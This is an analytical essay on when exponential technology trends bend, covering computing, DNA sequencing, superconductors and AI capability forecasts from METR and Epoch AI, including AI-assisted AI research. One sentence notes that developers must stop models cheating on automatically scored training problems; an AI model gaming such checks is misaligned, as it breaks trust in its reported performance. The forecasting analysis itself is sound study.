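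Whether computing "grew exponentially" depends on how strictly one uses the word. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes a dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who had criticised claims of exponential trends in computing. Kurzweil compared a computer he had used in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, with a then-recent $2,000 machine that ran a billion. If the old machine cost $4 million, instructions per dollar had increased about eight million-fold, or 23 doublings in some 35 years. But comparing two machines can't establish whether the growth rate was constant, which is what Tuomi disputed. MIRI points out that Tuomi had never claimed that progress was linear.

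A long record of how well a function has been performed can still correct a forecast based on a short record of one device. Magee argues that Moore was lucky in 1965 because, without knowing it, he was extending a trend in information processing that was already about 50 years old. Moore could equally have fitted a logistic curve to his few data points. Magee calculates that this curve would have levelled off below 10,000, whereas the actual figure had reached about a billion by 2008.

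The same reasoning would have failed for aircraft. By 1976 the airspeed record had been rising for decades, first with propellers and then with jets. A forecaster who relied on that long trend rather than on the state of the jet engine would have wrongly expected the record to keep rising.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves is a common explanation for the long computing trends. The blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) applies it to storage and bandwidth as well as computation, and adds that the Great Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully change the long-run trend.

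Suppose that a technology starts with a performance of 1 and that its first approach levels off at 100 after 15 years. A replacement takes it to 10,000 over the next 15 years, and another takes it to 1,000,000 over the 15 after that. On a logarithmic scale the result is a straight line with ripples in it. If a new approach arrives every D years and raises the ceiling by a factor r, the long-run doubling time is

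D / log₂ r

which is 2.3 years here. The trend stays exponential only if this ratio stays constant. The next table shows what happens if the third approach disappoints:

| Third approach | Rise in ceiling | Years taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100-fold | 15 | 2.3 years |
| Ten years late | 100-fold | 25 | 3.8 years |
| On time but weaker | 10-fold | 15 | 4.5 years |

The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the replacement will arrive on time. Companies look harder for alternatives when their current method slows down, which is an economic reason to expect some regularity. But searching harder helps only if a workable alternative exists, and a laboratory may need decades to turn a discovery into a product.

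How long a trend stalls depends largely on how far the replacement is behind. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and improves faster. If the old approach stops improving when it is G times as good as its challenger, and the challenger doubles every T years, the plateau lasts

T × log₂ G

years:

| Old approach's lead when it stops | Challenger doubles every year | Challenger doubles every 3 years |
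|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 10 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 30 years |

Plateaus in the AI Impacts series averaged 21 years, which would fit a challenger that started seven doublings behind and doubled every three years. Without a challenger, the formula gives no end date. In computing, there was usually a challenger. Engineers had built transistors years before vacuum tubes reached their limits, so the gap was small by then.

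Singh and colleagues doubt that S-curves explain much. They describe long-run progress as a random walk around an exponential, and think that short stretches merely look like S-curves. If so, the trend does not depend on a series of well-timed replacements. But they cite Farmer and Lafond for this, who excluded technologies whose costs did not fall significantly. The excluded technologies could easily include some whose replacement never arrived.

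### New approaches that made progress faster

The argument for extrapolation treats a change of approach as a danger to the trend, but it can also push a trend upwards. The clearest example is DNA sequencing. Until the mid-2000s most laboratories used a method that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977, which sorts copies of a DNA fragment by length to read off its letters. Newer machines read millions of fragments side by side. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what a human genome costs at the centres it funds, and its figures switch to the newer machines in January 2008:

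| Period | Cost per genome | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to October 2015 | $7,700 to $1,200 | 18 months |

After four years the cost was again falling at about its old rate, so the new approach seems to have caused a single large drop without much changing the long-run rate. If the cost had kept halving every 20 months from October 2007, a genome would still have cost about $240,000 in 2015, nearly 200 times the actual figure. Extending the five-month halving time from 2011 would have been as wrong as extending the old trend from 2007.

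In its investigation of discontinuous progress, AI Impacts looked for even more abrupt changes and measured each by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far. It found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons advanced explosive energy per kilogram by thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but there was no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

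Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show both kinds of break in one series, a jump and a plateau. In 1985, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was 23 kelvin. Researchers then discovered a new class of copper-oxide ceramics, and by 1987 the record was 93 kelvin. AI Impacts counts the largest step as 140 years of progress, and finds that a 27-year plateau began in 1988. A forecaster who knew only that the approach had changed could not have known whether to expect the jump or the plateau.

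These cases can't show how often a new approach speeds up progress, because AI Impacts searched for jumps. A new approach that is no better than the old one rarely changes a graph of the best performance, since people keep using the old one.

### Is the condition circular?

If every break in a trend counts as proof that the basic approach changed, the requirement that the approach stay the same is circular, just as the economic value requirement would be if it were met whenever somebody pays. It is also useless for forecasting, because the only sign of a new approach would be the break the forecaster wanted to predict.

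Definitions that leave out performance avoid this objection. Dosi and Nelson call progress "normal" if it follows the existing trajectory, however large or fast it is, and "radical" only if it comes with a new paradigm. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, also predict that regular patterns of improvement will survive changes in market conditions, such as relative prices, and that disruptions to these patterns will coincide with radical changes in the underlying knowledge. This prediction is falsifiable because an observer can study the knowledge and the pattern separately.

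It is easy to slip back into circular reasoning, because people usually write the history of a technology with its graph in front of them. Nagy and colleagues avoided this. They used a statistical method to find the most likely date for a break in each series, but declined to interpret those dates as technological revolutions. They also asked how a forecaster who allows two trends in the past could rule out another in the future, and quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

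The condition is not circular if changes of approach and breaks in trend can occur separately, and they do:

| | Trend kept going without a sharp break | Trend broke |
|---|---|---|
| Same approach | Transistors per chip over many generations | Clock speeds after 2004; longest bridge span in 1931 |
| New approach | Calculations per dollar as integrated circuits replaced separate transistors | DNA sequencing; superconductors |

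The George Washington Bridge in New York is one of AI Impacts' ten largest jumps. Its main span was almost twice as long as the previous record, but it was a suspension bridge with steel cables, like earlier ones. At least two more of the ten, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War, also seem to have been mainly larger versions of existing designs. If every break in a trend counted as a change of approach, these would all count as new technologies, and an engineer of the time would have been unlikely to agree.

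The table therefore shows that the condition isn't circular, but it also weakens the case for it. The clock-speed trend ended even though the basic approach hadn't changed, and calculations per dollar kept growing when the approach did change. The condition could still be useful if breaks were much more common after a change of approach than at other times, but a few well-known cases can't show whether they are.

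### What an advance criterion would need

A usable criterion would have to identify a change of approach from information available before the trend breaks. The simplest safeguard against judging by the trend itself is to have engineers read descriptions of a technology at two dates, with all performance figures removed, and decide whether the approach was the same. If engineers working independently often disagreed, the definition would be too vague to use.

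The criterion also has to specify the level of description and when a change counts as having happened. The date matters a great deal for DNA sequencing, because the first of the new machines went on sale in 2005, more than two years before the institute's costs began to fall sharply. Dating the change to the first commercial sale would have given a forecaster time to react, but counting it only once most laboratories had switched would have given little or no warning.

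The best evidence of a change in basic approach is probably the list of problems engineers are working on, because it changes early and has no direct connection to the performance graph. A forecaster could compile it from conference programmes, job advertisements or industry roadmaps. In electronics, a list from 1950 would have included both vacuum problems, which some engineers were still working on, and the purity of crystals. Forecasters would still have to judge how much of the list must change to count as a new approach, and they should settle that threshold on old cases before applying it to new ones.

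Patents offer a more mechanical test, which could flag a change when the leading products start to draw on a different domain. But the formula that Guo and colleagues used requires three years of citations, and the overlap method depends on two classification systems, one of which the US patent office has since abandoned. Singh and colleagues instead estimate rates of improvement from how central a domain's patents are in the citation network, a measure that earlier work had tested on 30 technologies. Those tests compared average rates between technologies, so they don't show whether the measure can predict when the rate will change within one technology.

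A criterion must also be selective. If 90 of every 100 decades counted as having a change of approach, the criterion would have predicted nearly every past break in a trend, but it would still be worthless because it would also have predicted breaks in most of the decades that had none.

Even a good criterion would only show that the old rate of improvement had become less reliable. Without further information, forecasters should widen the forecast in both directions rather than lower it. They can do better if they can measure the new approach. If it is ten times worse than the old one but doubles in performance every year, while the old one doubles every three, it will overtake the old one in about five years, and the trend will probably steepen at that point. If the old approach stalls while the new one is still a thousand times worse, the same calculation gives a decade without progress.

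## Changes of method in AI since 2019

Since 2019, nearly every leading language model has been a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Over those years, developers changed how they train transformers and how much computing the models use to answer a question.

Until 2024, most of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. According to Epoch AI, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train in 2019, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon rose from two seconds to five minutes as training compute grew 10,000-fold.

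In 2022 developers added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to turn text predictors into chatbots that gave answers people preferred. From 2024 they also applied it to problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out intermediate steps, and the training rewards attempts that end in a correct answer. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer because they write much more before reaching it.

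### Epoch AI's test for a break

Epoch AI estimates that the record score on its Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it. The increase is 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%. It started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record when they came out, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date. It tried 5,000 dates and chose the one with the smallest squared errors.

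Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The fit with a break did better on both, by 13.5 to 1 on one and 5.7 to 1 on the other. The size and date of the break are much less certain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

That interval ends before the first reasoning models came out, but they could still be the cause, because the early date may only reflect the requirement that the two lines meet. In a later analysis, Epoch AI separated reasoning models from other models and found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. o1-mini scored 136.6, about five points above where the slower trend would have put the best model in September 2024. A new line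 that starts five points higher and rises eight points a year faster crosses the old one five-eighths of a year earlier, in late January 2024. A sudden jump in September could therefore look like a change of slope the previous winter or spring.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated this with each new observation. On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress changed speed once or is still accelerating.

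The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration may be much weaker in other areas.

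### METR's doubling times

METR did not search for a break. It repeated its usual straight-line fit without the older models. METR reports these doubling times for its original tasks and for the larger set it adopted in January 2026:

| Models included | Original tasks | Newer tasks | Yearly growth on newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
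| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The rows share the most recent models, so they are not independent. The fit for 2019 onwards uses older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test on the newer tasks.

Changing the tasks was enough to make progress look faster. On the original task set, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, which implies a doubling every 172 days between their release dates. On the newer set, their horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes, which implies a doubling every 151 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

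The human completion times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, the newest models' horizons are too high as well, and the recent trend is too steep. foxphilip adds in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the evidence for two separate trends is less clear at 80% reliability.

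### What else could have steepened the line

GPT-4 may have made the years before 2024 look unusually slow. The record on Epoch AI's index barely moved for almost a year after its release:

| Period | Record at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 125.8 to 126.6 | 1 |
| February to June 2024 | 126.6 to 130.0 | 11 |
| June to December 2024 | 130.0 to 142.3 | 25 |
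| December 2024 to November 2025 | 142.3 to 154.0 | 13 |

If GPT-4 was well above the trend, part of the acceleration was a return to the normal pace. The fastest growth came in the second half of 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and the pace then fell by half. That pattern looks more like a jump followed by a moderately steeper trend than a doubling of speed.

Non-reasoning models also improved faster. Their best score rose by 11 points in the year after February 2024, compared with less than one point in the year before. GPT-4's head start explains some of this, and newer models may have been trained on text generated by reasoning models. Still, reasoning models can't have been the only reason progress sped up.

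Another possible cause is the way progress is measured. Lewis objects to the index because benchmark designers choose tasks that current models can nearly do, and the same objection applies to METR's tasks. If this choice of tasks is a cause, the agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it appears.

The acceleration may also be temporary. Developers used little compute for reinforcement learning at first, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Epoch AI estimated that o3 used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, while a slide from the launch of Grok 4 implied about 100%. That increase is 3.3 doublings, but once reinforcement learning takes half of all training compute, its share can double only once more. Some forecasters therefore expected slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The index showed no slowdown in the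 first half of 2026. Its record score rose by about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 15 points a year from then until June 2026.

### One approach or two

AI has arguably kept the same basic approach since 2019. Developers still build reasoning models by pretraining a transformer on text, reinforcement learning was already part of the method in 2022, and models produce longer answers by running the same network more times. On this reading, AI has followed one trend at varying speed since 2019, and a forecaster should use all of the data.

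The case for a new approach rests on the new work engineers have to do. Before 2024, they mainly needed more text, larger models and more chips. Now they also have to write many problems that a program can score, stop models from cheating on them, and decide how much computing to use for each answer. If new kinds of engineering work amount to a new approach, the approach changed in 2024, and the present trend is only about two years old.

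The forecasts differ by up to two years if both start from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026:

| Data used | Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | late 2027 |

Even the slowest forecast gives an earlier date for tasks of one working month than Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025, because recent models are above the trend line in that paper. A forecaster who uses the long-run slope but starts from the latest model therefore assumes that the jump above the line was real and will last.

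The choice also affects how uncertain the forecast is. In Farmer and Lafond's simpler formula, the variance of a three-year forecast is proportional to 3 + 9/m, where m is the number of years of data. This gives 4.3 for seven years and 7.5 for two, so the error band is about a third wider if the change of method counts as a new approach. The real difference is larger, because two years of data are also too few to estimate well how noisy the trend is.

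The evidence favours treating AI since 2019 as one approach with a major addition, because the parts that stayed the same still account for much of the models' performance. But calling it one approach doesn't justify forecasting with the older rate of progress. The recent rate is the better guide for the next year, as it has already lasted through several generations of models. For forecasts of three years or more, the long-run rate deserves considerable weight, since reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep growing.

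### How much came from a few large changes

The long-run trend also depends on an earlier change of method. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a doubling roughly every nine months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

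Researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in compute efficiency. From the literature, the researchers estimated that other innovations contributed less than another factor of ten, which puts the total gain below a factor of 100.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as compute increased. By extrapolating this trend to the largest models, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers. Much of the rest came from a 2022 change in how developers balance model size against the amount of training text.

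Suppose a new method needs half as much compute as the old one in a small training run, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run 10,000 times as large, the new method is 32 times as efficient as the old one. Someone who measures progress only at the frontier will see years of steady algorithmic improvement as training runs grow, even if nobody has invented anything since.

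Growth in compute and progress in algorithms are therefore less separate than they look. If compute stopped growing, much of the apparent progress in algorithms would stop too. A steady trend can also depend on a rare invention. The study only covers the years up to 2023, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning on reasoning was another change of that size.

### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

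Some researchers think that no addition to language models will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. According to Astral Codex Ten, two prominent sceptics are Yann LeCun, who thinks the first AGI may use deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) but won't be a language model, and Gary Marcus, who expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

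One argument for this view is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which may limit them to roughly what people already know. People developed farming, science and computers without such examples to copy, so the brain must learn in some other way that nobody yet understands. Reinforcement learning can let a model find solutions no human has written down, but it works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can quickly check whether a plan for a new company is good.

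The most radical form of the argument implies faster progress. Some of its defenders expect a brain-like method to need less than a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. They think it might go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human ability within two years. In that case METR's graph could flatten and then jump, and an extrapolation would be wrong in both periods.

In May 2026 Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that AGI could still be close even if it requires a new paradigm. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so by Lindy's law he expected a comparable advance in about nine more, with a 25% chance of one within three. He expected an advance as large as deep learning in about 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within five. He also expected laboratories to keep several proposals in reserve. If language models stopped improving, he predicted "a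 few months of confusion" before progress resumed at its previous rate.

Alexander's estimate of the waiting time is reasonable but very uncertain. His list of landmarks has none between 1967 and 2010. Someone who applied the same rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark in about 1985, 25 years too early. Under the rule, a wait that long has a chance of about one in five, so it doesn't refute the rule. But the list contains only methods that succeeded, and Alexander chose them with hindsight.

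For a pause in progress to last only a few months, a replacement for the transformer would have to be nearly ready. Researchers have built several alternatives, including Mamba, that perform about as well as the transformer but not clearly better, so a laboratory whose transformers had stopped improving would gain little by switching to one of them.

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building up computing power that laboratories now have. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues partly supports him, because a method whose advantage grows with compute would show that advantage soonest in the largest data centres. But such a method could also look unremarkable in the small experiments that laboratories use to decide what to scale up.

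The arrival of reasoning models is the only recent test of "the same rate", and their scores started higher and then rose more than twice as fast instead of continuing the old slope. They also arrived while ordinary language models were still improving, so they don't show how long progress would pause if the old method had already stalled. Alexander's reply is therefore a good argument against assuming that a new paradigm must be decades away, but a much weaker one for expecting the graph to stay straight.

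### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies now use their own models to help develop the next ones. This adds to the research effort behind each improvement, so it could change the trend even if the basic approach stayed the same.

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below a doubling, and the company considered more than a doubling plausible. After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

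METR's own estimate is that Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is based on eleven weeks that METR spent at the company between August and October. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

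The Indian Express quotes METR as saying it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Public scores allow a rough comparison. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then to the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But if the comparison ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is 16 points a year, 1.3 times as fast.

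Much of the public evidence therefore comes from a single model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the data from public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. The stronger evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from Anthropic's unreleased models.

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

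Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. By Amdahl's formula for computers with many cores, speeding up 55% of the work 12-fold makes the whole about twice as fast. The unchanged 45% could include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which experiments should get computing power.

OpenAI has measured the share of real research tasks that its agents complete. For tasks of two to four hours, that share doubled between March and October 2026, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company's research as a whole has become. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028.

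### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, since better models help build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that this feedback could not yet keep progress accelerating on its own.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains when automating AI research would make software progress accelerate. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Let r be the number of further doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research effort produces. If r is 1.5, one doubling leads to 1.5 more, then 2.25, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, one doubling leads to 0.7 more, then 0.49, and the series adds up to only 3.3 doublings.

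Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has been growing, so r is probably above 1. But this estimate comes from years when compute was also growing quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that inventions that don't depend on scale brought less than a 100-fold gain in eleven years, efficiency at a fixed scale doubled only about every 20 months. The full 22,000-fold gain implies a doubling every nine months. An r of 1.5 calculated from the full gain would then fall to about 0.7. The feedback would still speed up research, but it would fade unless companies kept adding chips.

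People also still do part of the work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interprets METR's conclusions to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though the pace could increase further by default. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

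In the Amdahl example, even infinitely fast AI would make research only 2.2 times as fast while 45% of the work took as long as before. If that share fell to 20%, the same 12-fold speed-up on the rest would make research almost four times as fast. So how much the pace changes next depends mainly on which parts of research AI still can't speed up.

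## Predicting when the AI trend will bend

Companies keep much of the evidence about AI's effect on AI research private, but their models' test results are mostly public. It is hard to tell from those results alone when the trend is about to end, as an attempt from early 2026 illustrates. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania concluded from METR's time horizons that growth was already slowing.

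### Why a ceiling stays hidden

Logistic growth is exponential growth minus a term that starts out very small. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the equation as

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is the growing quantity, k is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The subtracted term is A/K times as large as the first one. When A is 1% of the ceiling, growth is therefore only 1% slower than exponential, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% slower.

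A forecaster has to estimate k from the same data, and a slightly higher k can hide a ceiling. In this example both curves begin at a time horizon of one hour and reach eight hours after 21 months:

| Months | Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 12.7 hours |
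| 35 | 32 hours | 17.2 hours |
| 42 | 64 hours | 20.4 hours |

The curves never differ by more than 9% in the first 21 months, but after another 21 months one is three times as high as the other. METR's measurements are far too noisy to reveal a 9% difference. METR (2026) reports that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for recent models. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

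METR's researchers decided against fitting a sigmoid for this reason. The revised version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), explains that an exponential with two parameters already fitted very well, with an r² of at least 0.96. Because they had only 12 frontier models, they expected a curve with more parameters to overfit, following the noise in the data and forecasting worse. The trend showed no sign of levelling off, so they considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Early data can also hide an acceleration. The researchers considered a double exponential, whose growth rate itself rises, and noted that it can look the same as an ordinary exponential.

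### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), later published at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the data do show a bend. It fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 models, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If the fit is right, growth in hours had already been slowing for eight months when the preprint came out in February 2026.

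The result depends heavily on how they measured the distance between the curve and the data. They chose the sigmoid with the smallest squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR uses the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 14 minutes instead of 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 300 minutes instead of 320, the first error is fourfold and the second is about 6%. Yet the error for Claude Opus 4.5 counts almost four times as much as the one for GPT-4 in squared minutes, while in squared logarithms the error for GPT-4 counts about 460 times as much.

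A curve fitted to horizons in minutes or hours, rather than to their logarithms, therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons METR measures least precisely. On the original tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20. If errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, as METR's error bars suggest, fitting to logarithms is better because it gives the same percentage error the same weight at every horizon. Employers pay for hours of work, which is a reason to report the forecast in hours but not to fit the curve in hours.

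Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that comparing their curves with METR's isn't fair, because each minimises a different kind of error. Their curves also have more parameters, and they judged the curves on the same data they used to fit them. They call a plateau a highly plausible alternative to exponential growth and say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast.

A better test of sigmoid forecasts would fit each curve to early data and score it on later data, as Epoch AI did when it looked for an acceleration. Epoch AI's results don't show how well a sigmoid would have done, because none of the eight curves it tested levels off, and it restricted several of them so that they could only steepen.

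### When abilities multiply

The preprint's other model explains why progress might have looked exponential until now. It treats an AI system's capability as the product of base ability and reasoning ability, each of which follows its own sigmoid. When Ge and colleagues fitted this model, the inflection point for base ability came just after the release of o1-preview in September 2024, and the one for reasoning ability lay in the near future. On this account, reasoning drove most of the gains in the two years after that release, while base ability was already levelling off.

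They support the model with a theorem about a product of any number of sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints. With three components the product is

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · σ(x − 3α)

where σ is the logistic function, x stands for time and α is the gap between midpoints. Far below its midpoint, each component grows exponentially at the same rate. Since growth rates add when quantities multiply, the product at first grows three times as fast as a single component. Once one component has levelled off it grows twice as fast, and after another has levelled off it grows only as fast as the last one. If each component alone would double every 21 months, the product doubles every 7 months, then every 10.5 months, then every 21 months, and finally stops.

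With α equal to 4, the growth over four equal stretches of time is:

| Stretch of time | Doublings of the product | Share of the ceiling at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 16.3 | 0.0003% |
| 4 to 8 | 11.5 | 0.9% |
| 8 to 12 | 5.8 | 49% |
| 12 to 16 | 1.0 | 98% |

Growth starts to slow early on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale the product is still below 1% of its ceiling when two of the three components have reached their midpoints, and almost all of the visible rise comes with the last component. The theorem's general bounds have the same shape, with the logarithm of the product below its ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the number of components still to come.

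Growth can stay exponential only if a new component starts to rise whenever an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues accept this and expect a plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs, but they leave it to others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. The theorem can't be used to judge that, because it assumes a fixed number of components. Each component is also assumed to have a ceiling, so the plateau itself is an assumption and the data can determine only when it comes.

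Past advances give some reason to expect more components. In his list of landmarks on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer to 2017, training on human preferences to 2022 and reasoning to 2024. The gaps shrink from seven years to five to two, though recent advances may look larger now than they will in ten years. Still, limiting a model to two components needs a justification. Ge and his co-authors mention data, model size and instruction tuning as other sources of progress, but say that too little public information exists to model them separately.

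Whether the abilities multiply is also debatable. If they add instead, the total grows at close to the rate of its fastest large component, and a base ability that levels off matters much less. Ge and his co-authors call multiplication a plausible assumption that needs substantial work to validate.

### What METR measured next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models on either side of June 2025 had horizons of about 2 hours (OpenAI's o3) and about 3.5 hours (GPT-5). A logistic curve with its inflection between them should therefore level off between 4 and 7 hours.

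METR's later estimates were well above that. After its March 2026 correction, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. A factor-of-two error could lower the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate to about 6 hours, so that estimate alone would not have been decisive. Both estimates also depend on the same small number of long tasks. Even so, the claim that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025 is now very hard to defend.

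Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) declared the preprint refuted even sooner, because OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models on the day it appeared. That was premature, since a product launch does not measure the time horizon. The verdict turned out to be right about the single sigmoid, but it is still too early to reject the model that multiplies two abilities. That model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 before flattening, and METR's plot, as Nguyen and Fithian describe it, ended with Claude Mythos in May.

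METR's November 2026 update is the first evidence from after the two projections diverge. It reportedly found continued exponential growth in some capabilities, which counts against an early plateau. The abstract of the ICML version repeats that the inflection point has already passed and doesn't mention any of METR's later measurements.

A future bend in METR's plot would not prove that AI progress had slowed, because very long tasks may turn out to be disproportionately hard for AI. In that case, the plot would bend even if models kept improving at the same pace.

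### Forecasts of slowdown that came too early

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but objects that this rarely happens at the moment somebody analyses the data. He gives three cases and ranks the preprint by Ge and his co-authors first.

Solar power ranks second. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that the growth of solar installations would level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but birth rates kept falling below its projections. Alexander adds that the decline may have ended in South Korea in the past year but continues in Colombia and Chile.

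Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they show that expert bodies can make the same mistake for many years in a row, but not how often forecasts of a slowdown are wrong. One could just as easily list forecasters who extended a trend too far, including anyone who expected processors to reach 20 gigahertz or airliners to fly at 2,000 knots.
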